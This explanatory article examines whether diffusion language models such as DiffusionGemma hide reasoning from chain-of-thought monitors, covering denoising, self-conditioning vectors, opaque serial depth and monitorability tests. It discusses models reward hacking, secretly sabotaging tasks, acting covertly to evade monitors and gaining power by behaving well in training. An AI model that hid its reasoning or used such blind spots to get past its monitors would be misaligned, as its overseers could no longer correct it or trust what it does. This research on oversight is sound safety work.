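# Whether diffusion language models make AI reasoning materially harder to read

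## How do diffusion language models write, and what makes reasoning legible?

A diffusion language model drafts a whole block of text at once, then refines the draft over several passes. Most language models instead write one small unit of text at a time and never revise what they have written. Researchers first applied diffusion, a technique best known from image generators, to language in 2021. Diffusion language models reached a wider public in June 2026, when Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma, which anyone can download and run.

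The difference matters to AI safety because developers, outside researchers and automated monitors read models' written reasoning for signs of error, cheating or bad intent. Ordinary language models often write out this reasoning before they answer, but a model that works through drafts may do some of its reasoning in drafts that nobody reads. How serious this is depends on what passes from one draft to the next and on what a reader needs from the finished text.

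### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. DiffusionGemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens. The network converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The embeddings pass through a fixed number of layers, and the network then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run from input to predictions is called a forward pass.

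An autoregressive model uses each forward pass to choose a single next token. It adds that token to the text and runs again on the longer text. The probability of a text of L tokens is therefore a product with one factor per token:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁)

Given "17 × 6 =", a model that writes left to right might continue with "60 + 42 = 102". If every number and sign counts as one token (real vocabularies often split numbers up), the first forward pass gives "60", the next gives "+", and the fifth gives "102". When the model computes "102", its input already contains "60 + 42", so only one addition remains. The model cannot change tokens it has already written. If it had written "62" instead of "60", the error would have stayed, and every later token would have depended on it. ICLR Blogposts' *dLLM*, a tutorial on diffusion models, lists this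 among the inherent drawbacks of writing left to right.

The "60 + 42" is a short chain of thought, which is reasoning that a model writes out before or alongside its answer. A forward pass has a limited number of layers, so when a hard problem needs a calculation too long for one pass, the model has to write out intermediate steps and take them back in as input. (Opaque serial depth measures how much a model can compute without doing this.) The written reasoning also helps overseers. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), an audit from Google DeepMind, points out that reward hacking, where a model games a test instead of doing the task, often shows up only in the chain of thought.

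But ordinary models are not a fixed standard of comparison, so a claim that diffusion makes reasoning harder to read has to specify the comparison model and the date. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects what the leading developers disclosed up to October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its earlier models. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, but still described its reasoning as legible.

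### Starting from blanks

Masked diffusion is the easiest kind of text diffusion to follow. It begins with a row of blanks and fills them in. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed that it works at the scale of 8 billion parameters with LLaDA, which they trained from scratch.

Training goes as follows. Take a text, draw a number t at random between 0 and 1, and blank out each token with probability t. The network then predicts the missing tokens from the ones that remain, and training adjusts it to reduce

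Loss = −E [ (1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | the partly blanked text) ],

where the sum runs over the blanked positions only. The factor 1/t keeps heavily blanked texts, which contribute many terms to the sum, from dominating. Since t takes every value between 0 and 1, one network learns both to supply a single missing word and to draft a passage from nothing.

To write, the model starts with a response made entirely of blanks and runs a series of denoising steps. Each step is one forward pass over all the positions, followed by an update of their contents. The network predicts a token for every blank at once. The sampler, the procedure that turns predictions into text, keeps the predictions in which the network has most confidence and blanks out the rest again. Here is the multiplication in three steps, with predictions made up for the purpose:

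| Denoising step | Prediction for the blanks | Kept | Text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 17 × 6 = □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | 60 + 40 = 112 | "+" and "=" | 17 × 6 = □ + □ = □ |
| 2 | 60 + 42 = 92 (the signs already stand) | "60" and "42" | 17 × 6 = 60 + 42 = □ |
| 3 | 102 | "102" | 17 × 6 = 60 + 42 = 102 |

The schedule determines how many tokens Nie and colleagues' sampler keeps at each step. When it moves from noise level t to a lower level s, it blanks out a fraction s/t of its new predictions. With three equal steps, that fraction is two thirds, then one half, then zero, so the sampler fills five blanks in groups of roughly two, two and one.

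The model filled the line in three passes instead of five, which is the commercial attraction. Plain masked diffusion discards the wrong guesses, 112 and 92, and starts the next pass from the partly filled line alone. The order of filling also depends on the model. Here the answer came last, but if the network had given "102" high confidence at the outset, the sampler would have kept it in step 1 and filled in the sum around it afterwards. The finished line would look exactly the same.

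Keeping every prediction from the first pass can introduce errors because the sampler picks each token without regard to what it is picking elsewhere in the same step. For example, there are at least two sensible ways to split 17 × 6, as 60 + 42 or as 51 + 51. If the network gives both a reasonable probability, independent choices can produce "60 + 51", which matches neither. Once "60" is in place, the next pass can take it into account. Keeping only confident predictions reduces these errors, and *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes this as the usual choice in practice, since it works better than unmasking positions at random. However, the most confident predictions are not necessarily the most important. According to the ICLR tutorial, they are often grammatical or structural, so the form of a passage can be set before its content, as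 with the plus and equals signs in the table.

In this plain form, the sampler never changes a filled position, though masked diffusion doesn't require this restriction. *MDPO* (2025) points out that LLaDA's sampler reconsiders only positions that were blank at the start of the step, and proposes a variant that can also blank out earlier choices. Claims about what masked diffusion can or cannot hide therefore need to specify the sampler.

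### Random tokens, or no tokens at all

Uniform-state diffusion uses random tokens from the vocabulary as noise instead of blanks. Training replaces each token with a random one with some probability, and writing starts from a block of random tokens. The multiplication might begin as "17 × 6 = lamp 3 of % Tuesday", read "60 + 42 = 92" some steps later, and end with 102. Any position can change at any step. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* gives this as the reason for choosing random tokens over blanks, where a word stays fixed once filled in, even when the surrounding text later shows it to be wrong.

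DiffusionGemma is one such model. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and state the answer before the reasoning. Its leading prediction for the answer was first −1, then −15, then the correct −25, and the whole response settled in five steps. The autoregressive model Gemma 4, given the same instruction, also began with −1. It could not revise that answer, so it had to append a correction when its working gave −25. The diffusion model's finished text is cleaner, and it contains no trace of either wrong answer.

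Drafts are slightly harder to inspect when diffusion uses random tokens instead of masks. A masked draft shows which positions are still blank, but in a block of random tokens, a reader can't tell from the text alone which words the model predicted and which are random, so they also need the model's probabilities.

Continuous diffusion models refine vectors instead of tokens, adding noise to embeddings and then removing it. Midway through the multiplication, the last position would hold a list of numbers somewhere among the embeddings of 92, 102 and 112. Words would appear only at the end, often by snapping each vector to the nearest vocabulary item. This kind of diffusion deserves particular attention for legibility because its intermediate states are not text. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) recounts how the approach flourished in 2022, almost disappeared after 2023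 and came back in 2026. Dieleman, who works on diffusion at Google DeepMind, attributes the revival mainly to the ease of compressing continuous models into very few steps.

All these models can write long outputs block by block. The model finishes one block, stops changing it, and starts the next with the finished text as context. It works in parallel within each block but writes the blocks from left to right. Masked models depend on this method, since *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking* reports that quality suffers when the blocks are too long.

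### DiffusionGemma step by step

Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma, a model designed for speed, by converting Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters that uses about 3.8 billion of them for any one token. The conversion used less than a tenth as many tokens as the original model's training. In the first stage, the model learned to restore 256-token blocks in which random tokens had replaced some of the real ones. The second stage combined reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, with training to reach those answers in fewer steps. The converted model still writes a chain of thought before its answer when asked to, and it can still write one token at a time.

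The block that the model refines is its canvas, 256 tokens long. Writing one canvas goes like this:

1. The network processes the prompt and any text already finished, and stores the results for reuse. Attention, the mechanism by which one position draws on others, runs only backwards here, as in an ordinary model.
2. The sampler fills the canvas with 256 random tokens. Each position also has a self-conditioning vector, which starts at zero.
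3. A forward pass over the canvas produces a probability for every vocabulary token at every position. Attention now runs in both directions, so the end of the canvas can influence its beginning.
4. From these probabilities the model computes a new self-conditioning vector for each position.
5. The sampler draws a candidate token for each position, keeps the candidates at the most certain positions, and puts fresh random tokens everywhere else.
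6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, up to a maximum of 48 forward passes.

The self-conditioning vector is what sets DiffusionGemma apart from the plain schemes above. For position i it is an average of token embeddings, each weighted by the probability that the model has just given to that token:

sᵢ = Σᵥ pᵢ(v) · e(v)

Here v runs over the whole vocabulary, e(v) is the embedding of token v, and pᵢ(v) is its probability at position i. The model divides its raw scores by a temperature before computing the probabilities, and this temperature falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the 48 possible steps, which makes later predictions sharper. At the next step, a small network transforms sᵢ, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the canvas's current token at that position.

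Suppose the model gives the last position of the multiplication a probability of 0.6 for "102", 0.3 for "112" and 0.1 for "92". A token can record only one of these, but the vector is 0.6 · e(102) + 0.3 · e(112) + 0.1 · e(92), so it carries all three candidates, with their weights, into the next pass. Dieleman explains that without self-conditioning, each step has to work out its predictions afresh from the canvas, although the previous step did nearly the same work. Passing the old prediction along lets the network adjust an estimate it already has. Self-conditioning improves text diffusion a great deal, for reasons that remain unclear, but it also means that the visible canvas is no longer the complete state of the process.

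To decide which positions are certain enough, the sampler computes the entropy of the prediction at each position, Hᵢ = −Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v), which is zero when all the probability is on one token and grows as the probability spreads out. It then accepts positions in order of increasing entropy, as long as the entropies of those already accepted add up to no more than 0.1. Suppose the five positions of the multiplication have entropies of 0.01 for "=", 0.03 for "+", 0.05 for "60", 0.4 for "42" and 1.2 for the answer. The first three add up to 0.09, so the sampler also accepts "42". That brings the total to 0.49, so it does not accept the answer.

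Its position now receives a random token. The self-conditioning vector at that position holds the model's current prediction in full, but the renoised canvas contains none of it. Someone who watched only the tokens on the canvas would see "lamp" where the model was already leaning towards 102. The sampler also chooses which positions to accept afresh at every step, and Engels and colleagues stress that a position accepted earlier can drop out again.

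The process stops early if the average entropy over the canvas falls below 0.005 and the most probable tokens are unchanged from the previous step. In practice this happens after 12 to 16 steps, well short of 48. The output is then the most probable token at each position. A model that can revise its output does not necessarily revise it well. The released model solved none of the Sudoku puzzles in its developers' test, despite using about 41 steps on average. After some extra training on such puzzles, it solved 84% in about 11 steps.

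A finished canvas joins the context and no longer changes. The model then starts a new canvas with its self-conditioning vectors reset to zero, so information passes from one canvas to the next only through finished tokens. DiffusionGemma's responses to problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, averaged 6,445 tokens, or about 25 canvases. The model thus produces a long chain of thought in short parallel bursts, with readable text between them. How much reasoning fits into one burst depends on the canvas size, which is a design choice.

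### Four things a reader may want from written reasoning

People who call a chain of thought "readable" or "transparent" can mean several things. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines two of them and scores each from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning as written, in the language of their question. Incorrect reasoning can still be legible if it is clearly explained. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the reader would need to reach the same output.

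Legibility and coverage can occur separately. "The product of 17 and 6 is 102" is legible but covers nothing, because the step from question to answer is missing. If the working is instead written out in words and every letter is shifted thirteen places along the alphabet, "sixty plus forty-two" becomes "fvkgl cyhf sbegl-gjb". Coverage is complete, because every step is there and an expert could decode it, but legibility is close to zero. Emmons and colleagues checked their automated grader on texts damaged in these two ways. Encoding a text sharply lowered its legibility score, and cutting out steps lowered coverage while often leaving legibility high.

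They then graded five reasoning models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Legibility scores ranged from 97% to nearly 100% of the maximum, and coverage scores from 95% to 99%. These scores are useful reference points for the older autoregressive models, but they have limits. The grading covered only hard problems that the models had solved, and the set-up created no incentive to hide anything. The grader and the model used to check for bias were also Gemini models.

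In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a reasoning step faithful when its content reflects the internal computation that produced the output. The network must represent the step internally, and that representation must help cause the answer. A model that has memorized "17 × 6 = 102" could produce the answer from memory and add "60 + 42" because worked solutions usually look that way. The added line would be unfaithful despite having full legibility and coverage. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning. Faithfulness is by far the hardest of these properties to establish because it takes evidence from inside the network, and nobody can yet read a network's computation reliably enough to establish it in general.

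*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts Guan and colleagues' definition of monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some specified property of what a model does. Monitorability therefore depends on who is monitoring and what they are looking for. A monitor checking whether the answer is even will succeed with "60 + 42 = 102" whether or not the model ever performed the addition, so a text can be monitorable for that purpose without being faithful.

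Li and colleagues found a subtler version of this. They gave models factual questions, with and without a hint that appealed to an authority, and a monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer. Seven analyses of the network's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour, so the faithfulness of the reasoning remained unverified. A simple rule that used only the final answers did just as well as the monitor, so the result provides little evidence about the value of the written reasoning. Davies and Bearman treat that value as a separate condition, under which access to the chain of thought should let a monitor catch more than it would by watching actions alone.

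Monitoring can also fail when all the relevant text is available. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-14B analysed pieces of code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or wrong. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. It matched the human labels in 42% of cases, while always saying "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case it approved a claim that certain text-copying functions would overflow their memory, which could not happen because they all stop at the same end marker. There was some evidence that the written reasoning reflected real computation. Suppressing an internal direction associated with spotting a vulnerability changed 15 of 59 DeepSeek verdicts, against 5 to 11 for random directions, though that margin is small. Judging a technical argument is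 also harder than noticing a stated intention to cheat. Still, the experiment shows that a weak monitor can fail for reasons unrelated to hidden reasoning, so a poor monitoring score for a diffusion model would not by itself show that the architecture was the cause.

Evaluators of a diffusion model must also choose which text to grade. Emmons and colleagues' scores apply to a finished chain of thought, which for an autoregressive model also records the order in which the tokens were written. A diffusion model's finished canvas doesn't record that order. "17 × 6 = 60 + 42 = 102" gets the same score whether the model worked out the sum and then the answer, settled on 102 in the first pass and filled in the sum to fit, or held 92 for several steps before replacing it. A reader can tell these histories apart from the intermediate drafts, but only if the drafts are saved and the reader can understand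 them.

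## Why might parallel refinement hide reasoning, and how much could it hide?

People on AI safety forums began asking whether anyone could monitor diffusion language models as soon as Google demonstrated Gemini Diffusion on May 20, 2025. This experimental model turned random noise into text and code. Google's *Gemini Diffusion is our new experimental research model* (2025) reported that it wrote much faster than the company's fastest earlier model and coded equally well. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion*, a page introducing the model, also advertised that it could correct errors during generation.

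A day later, a first-time poster on the forum LessWrong asked, in *Which AI Safety techniques will be ineffective against diffusion models?* (2025), whether chain-of-thought monitoring could extend to diffusion models or whether their intermediate states would be too incoherent. One person, who disclaimed deep technical knowledge, replied with a guess that monitoring would not carry over well. In another forum discussion, about Gemini Diffusion, a commenter relayed a remark by the AI safety researcher Peter Barnett that diffusion models offer no clear way to get a faithful chain of thought. The commenter likened their backtracking to "neuralese", a forum term for reasoning that a model does in vectors instead of words. Another participant thought the contrast with ordinary models was exaggerated, because a diffusion model that writes anything long ends up working from left to right anyway,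 block by block. Nobody in either discussion offered evidence from the internal workings of a diffusion model.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), written by 41 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, raises a more general version of this worry. It argues that written reasoning gives overseers a valuable view of what a model is doing, and that new architectures could remove that view. Its examples are models that feed their own vectors back in as input and models that run the same layers several times before producing a token. Such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. The examples do not include diffusion, so applying the warning to DiffusionGemma requires further argument.

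By January 2026, this concern had appeared in industry guidance. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, advised developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, all else equal, at least until other ways of inspecting models offer similar insight.

### The argument in five premises

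Applied to diffusion, the argument runs as follows:

1. When today's autoregressive models reason at length, the reasoning has to pass through text.
2. Denoising adds serial steps that the finished text omits.
3. The order of the finished text need not be the order of the reasoning.
4. What the model hands from one step to the next need not be text.
5. Diffusion models will do work where oversight matters.

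If all of this holds, someone who reads only the finished text can miss reasoning that an autoregressive model would have had to write down.

The claim about autoregressive models rests on how information moves through a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. Within one forward pass, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones. If the last layer computes that 60 + 42 = 102, the first layer can use that result only after the model has written "102" and read it back in, so the text serves as the model's working memory.

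This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, since a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to use words much as people do, because the models learned to write by imitating human text. They also distinguish reasoning that a model has to write down from reasoning that it writes down out of habit. A new architecture can immediately remove the need to write reasoning down, though the habit might survive.

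An autoregressive model's need to write out long reasoning helps overseers only with harms that require such reasoning. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a Redwood Research paper, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the gravest harms do. To run an unauthorized copy of itself on its developer's computers, or to behave well in training in order to gain power later, a model would probably have to develop and revise a plan. Korbak and colleagues think that harms involving planning ahead and avoiding detection are likely to require long reasoning, but they call this an open question. When a harmful act needs little thought, an autoregressive model can also commit it without writing anything incriminating, so overseers lose less if a model uses diffusion instead.

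Denoising gives a model another way to extend a calculation, because each step can build on the one before. Only the last draft becomes the finished text. In an arithmetic test by its developers, for instance, DiffusionGemma replaced two wrong answers, and neither appeared in the finished text.

In autoregressive text, no token can depend on later tokens, so working written after an answer cannot have helped to produce it. In a diffusion model, later working can influence an earlier answer, and working that appears before an answer may have been fitted to it. Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma reasoned out of order in several case studies. Autoregressive models can also produce post-hoc reasoning, so token order doesn't prove that their reasoning is honest, but it does give readers some information about cause and effect. Saving a diffusion model's drafts would only partly make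 up for losing that information. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) imagine a draft that reads "The answer is 8" followed by one that reads "The answer is 7". A reader would learn that the model changed its best guess, but not why.

Models differ in what they pass from one step to the next. Plain masked diffusion passes only tokens and blanks, DiffusionGemma also passes self-conditioning vectors, and continuous diffusion passes only vectors. If a model passes only text, a developer can save the drafts and give them to a monitor, but if it passes vectors, the saved text may leave out something that the next step used.

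Hidden reasoning matters most in models used for consequential work. A diffusion model that completes sentences in an email program can hide little of importance, but one that writes and runs code on a company's servers could do real damage. Diffusion's speed makes it attractive for such agents, but developers will use it for them only if the models are capable enough.

### When is reasoning materially harder to read?

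A diffusion model's finished text will almost certainly leave out some intermediate work, even if only a few wrong guesses. The loss is material if the same monitor misses noticeably more than it would with an equally capable autoregressive model.

Suppose a monitor reads 100 transcripts in which an autoregressive model secretly sabotages its task, and catches 90. If it catches 88 out of 100 from a diffusion model, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it catches 70, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the monitor has missed three times as many attempts. The comparison is fair only if the monitor has the same false alarm rate on honest transcripts from both models, since it could catch more sabotage just by flagging more transcripts.

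Requiring equal ability separates the effect of architecture from the effect of capability, because a more capable model can do more without writing anything down, whatever its design. In the forum discussion *On recent results in LLM latent reasoning*, one participant objected that abilities will not stay constant when models gain hidden reasoning. The person who replied agreed that this was a problem when comparing just two very different models, but defended the approach for a larger pool of models with similar core abilities and different serial depths. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 are better matched than most pairs, since Google DeepMind converted one into the other, but they are only one pair, and the conversion may have changed the model's ability as well as how it writes.

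Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes a suitable test. Testers give the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and measure how well it can complete the side task without the monitor catching it. They first ask the model to avoid detection, then search for the prompt that works best, and finally fine-tune the model to act covertly.

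The harder versions matter because a model may keep writing down its intentions even when it no longer has to. Sheffield and colleagues expect a model that can reason elsewhere to lose this habit much more easily than one that must write in order to think. They add that training already puts some pressure on models to hide bad intentions, for instance when developers use a monitor's findings to adjust the next round of training. A diffusion model's reasoning might therefore be as readable as its autoregressive counterpart's in ordinary use, but less readable after a little training in concealment. That would also be a material difference if both models had received the same training.

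### Counting serial steps

Researchers can work out how much a model could compute between one readable point and the next from its design alone, whereas testing a monitor requires a trained model. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure of that amount of computation, called opaque serial depth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the network down into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count how many have to happen one after another, so operations that can run side by side count once. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because the first round adds four pairs, the second adds the four results in two pairs, and the third adds the remaining two. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. Counting layers would be simpler, but layers differ in how much they do, and in an unfamiliar design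 it may be unclear what counts as a layer.

A wiring diagram of such operations is called a circuit. If a network computes a function f, its depth is

Depth(f) = min_C max_P length(P),

where C ranges over the circuits that compute f, and P over the paths from an input to an output of C. The maximum finds the longest chain of operations in a given circuit, and the minimum selects the circuit in which that chain is shortest. The number of operations may grow only polynomially with the number of the network's parameters. Without that limit, a gigantic table of every possible input and its answer could stand in for any computation.

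The points in a computation that a person can read, including the prompt and the final output, divide it into stretches. The model's *opaque serial depth* is the depth of the deepest stretch.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through an example network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero.

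| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

If each hidden layer had 1,000 units instead of four, each sum would take ten rounds instead of two, and the total would rise to 25. The network would perform about a million multiplications instead of 24, nearly all in parallel. Depth is defined to exclude this added parallel work because parallel work cannot replace serial work on every problem. If widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, a computer can solve some problems in reasonable time that a shallow circuit of reasonable size cannot. One of them is a standard form of planning in which actions have partly random outcomes. A network of limited depth should therefore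 struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass.

The table below uses the same reasoning to show how depth grows in different designs. L is the number of layers, D the length of the vectors inside the network, T the number of tokens and K the number of hidden "thoughts". The formulas omit constant factors.

| Design | What a reader can see | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive transformer | Every token | L · (log T + log D) |
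| Recurrent network | Every token, but not the hidden state that runs alongside | (L + T) · log D |
| Continuous chain of thought | Only the prompt and the answer | K · L · (log T + log D) |

In an autoregressive transformer, each layer sums over the entries of a vector and, in its attention step, over the tokens of the text. The length of the text hardly affects the depth of this computation. By hand calculation, the small model Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 4,370 + 8 · log₂ T for a text of T tokens, so going from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 raises it only from 4,450 to 4,490.

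A recurrent network also passes a hidden state from each token to the next. Each step adds a link to the opaque chain, so the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. Some modern recurrent models avoid most of this growth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba, which normally runs as a recurrent network, has an equivalent parallel form, and depth is defined by the shallowest equivalent circuit.

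A model with a continuous chain of thought feeds its final vector back in as the next input and produces no words until it answers. If it has 1,000 such thoughts, its opaque serial depth is about 1,000 times that of one forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no bound on this depth in terms of network size and text length for a model that stores unreadable vectors in permanent memory, because the model can keep working on them from one conversation to the next.

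A diffusion model can fall at either end of this range, depending on whether its intermediate states are readable. If they are, the deepest hidden stretch of computation is a single denoising step. If they aren't, the hidden stretch covers every step on a canvas, and its depth grows in proportion to the number of steps.

### From 1.1 to 28.6 times the depth of Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues calculated both cases for DiffusionGemma, using an automatic counter that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published. They assumed a context of 256,000 tokens and, for the unreadable case, the maximum of 48 denoising steps. The last two rows of this table extrapolate from their figures to the number of steps the model normally takes.

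| Model | Opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable, 16 steps | about 210,000 | 9.9 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable, 12 steps | about 160,000 | 7.6 |

Engels and colleagues estimate that stopping after 12 to 16 steps reduces the depth to about a third of the maximum. Their two figures for DiffusionGemma differ by 584,445 over 47 additional steps, or 12,435 per step. The last two rows give slightly more precise estimates by assuming that every step adds this amount. Even if nobody can read anything between steps, the hidden computation in typical use is therefore eight to ten times as deep as Gemma 4's.

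Over a whole canvas, however, Gemma 4 does more serial computation than DiffusionGemma. It writes 256 tokens in 256 sequential forward passes, for a total depth of roughly 256 × 21,235, or 5.4 million, which is about nine times DiffusionGemma's worst case. This difference is why DiffusionGemma is faster. But Gemma 4 outputs a new token after each pass, so no hidden stretch of its computation is deeper than 21,235. DiffusionGemma may go through its entire smaller total before it produces any finished text.

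The length of the response doesn't change that limit, because only finished tokens pass from one canvas to the next. In a model with a continuous chain of thought, the stretch of hidden reasoning would keep growing until the answer. Korbak and colleagues' warning therefore applies less strongly to DiffusionGemma than to the models they had in mind.

All these figures are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a large network is intractable, so the counter measures the circuit that the program code describes. For the Gemma 3 models, its results were about 28% higher than careful hand calculations. It also overcounts in mixture-of-experts models, such as Gemma 4 26B and DiffusionGemma, which send each token through only a few specialized parts of the network. The code sorts tokens by expert and later undoes the sort, and the counter includes these steps even though they add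 no real serial depth. This probably explains why Gemma 4 26B appears deeper than the larger Gemma 4 31B, which has a figure of 13,750. Without the sorting, the growth formula puts DiffusionGemma's worst case at roughly 48 times Gemma 4's depth, so the true ratio could be higher or lower than 28.6.

Absolute figures also depend on what counts as an elementary operation. For Gemma 3 1B, the automatic counter gives 5,728 and Brown-Cohen and colleagues' hand calculation gives 4,490. Sheffield and colleagues, who let one operation combine two numbers in any way, get just over 1,900 for its 26 layers. The figures are therefore useful mainly as ratios between models counted the same way.

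A ratio of eight or ten is large by the standards of ordinary models. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth had grown slowly across open models in recent years, and they consider a doubling equivalent to years of normal scaling. They also think it possible that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI found substantially less monitorable than its predecessors, is two or three times as deep as those open models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The cause of the decline in monitorability is unclear, but if greater depth contributed to it, fairly small multiples of depth can matter.

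Depth measures what an architecture permits, and a model may use very little of it. In the Sudoku test, extra training taught DiffusionGemma to solve most of the puzzles and also cut its average number of steps, which reduced its hidden depth by about 70%. A model with high depth therefore does not necessarily reason in secret, though later training might teach it to do so without any change to the architecture.

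### Which intermediate states count as readable?

The figure is 1.1 or 28.6 depending on whether DiffusionGemma's intermediate states count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. The first is to test whether people, or language models standing in for them, can answer questions about the reasoning from an intermediate state alone. The second is to look at what training optimized that state for. If training mainly taught the model to imitate human text there, the words in the state should have their ordinary meanings.

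Based on how the models are trained, Brown-Cohen and colleagues rate the drafts of text diffusion models as more readable than the chains of thought of current reasoning models. Developers typically train a diffusion model one denoising step at a time and compare each result with real text, so nothing in training pushes the model to turn its drafts into a private code for later steps. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards a chain of thought for leading to correct answers, whatever the text looks like. DiffusionGemma has less of this advantage than a plain diffusion model because its second training stage included reinforcement learning and taught it to finish in fewer steps.

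The sharpest disagreement is over mixtures of tokens, such as DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider such mixtures readable because they consist of tokens with known meanings, but acknowledge that the number of combinations could make them hard to use. Three candidates at each of ten positions allow 59,049 different sequences, though research on ordinary models that reason with such mixtures suggests that only a few of the possible paths matter in practice.

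Sheffield and colleagues count the same kind of mixture as unreadable. The model never encountered a sum of several embeddings while learning to predict text, and such a sum has no clear counterpart in language. Under their rule, masked models such as LLaDA have a low opaque serial depth because they pass on only tokens, while DiffusionGemma has a high one. The researchers do not think tools for interpreting vectors can fully replace a written chain of thought, and they expect these tools to work less well as models grow.

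Their objection is reasonable, because a person can print the candidates as a list, but the network receives them as one vector and need not treat it as a list. What the network does with that vector is a question for experiments. Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma performed about as well when they passed on only a few likely tokens per position, which supports the lower figure. However, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning?* also reports cases in which models can learn to use the vectors.

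A model may be hard to follow even if it passes on only tokens. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that text diffusion will produce less legible reasoning than autoregressive generation, because so many positions change at once and the drafts look garbled. They expect heavy reinforcement learning to widen the gap. They therefore considered counting a state as readable only if it is small as well as made of words. One sentence per forward pass seems fine to them and 10,000 tokens seems worrying, and DiffusionGemma's 256 falls somewhere in between. They left this condition out of their main definition. A possible argument against it, they note, is that a model that can pass on only a few tokens at a time would gain more from packing hidden information into each one.

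The lower figure of 1.1 also assumes that someone saves and reads the drafts. If a monitor is given only the finished canvases, every denoising step is hidden from it, however readable the drafts were. For a response of 25 canvases, the drafts from 12 to 16 steps per canvas total 77,000 to 102,000 tokens, compared with 6,400 in the finished text. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that giving a monitor information from every step would make it considerably more expensive to run.

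## Do autoregressive models already reason in parallel, out of sight?

Defenders of diffusion models can reply that autoregressive models also do most of their work where nobody reads it. An autoregressive model processes every position in a prompt at the same time, and each layer computes a new vector at each position. With a 1,000-token prompt, a model with 26 layers, such as Gemma 3 1B, computes 26,000 vectors before it writes its first word. Every later token can draw on that work. The last layer also gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so several candidates remain possible until the sampler picks one. If working on 256 positions at once, in vectors, with several candidates at each, is a reason to distrust a diffusion model, then similar reasoning applies to autoregressive models.

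Much of this argument is right. How much it reduces the concern that diffusion models make reasoning harder to read depends on how much reasoning a model can do in one forward pass, and on whether repeated denoising allows more.

### Two steps in one token

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) includes the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that can write out its reasoning would write "86" first, but one that must answer immediately has to do both steps in one forward pass. Roughly, the earlier layers combine "Tesla", "age" and "died" into a vector that represents 86, and later layers use that vector to look up the element. The model then outputs "Radon" without ever writing the number 86.

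The order of the layers limits what a model can do this way. If the layers that look up elements all come before the layer where 86 becomes available, the model can store both facts and still fail to combine them.

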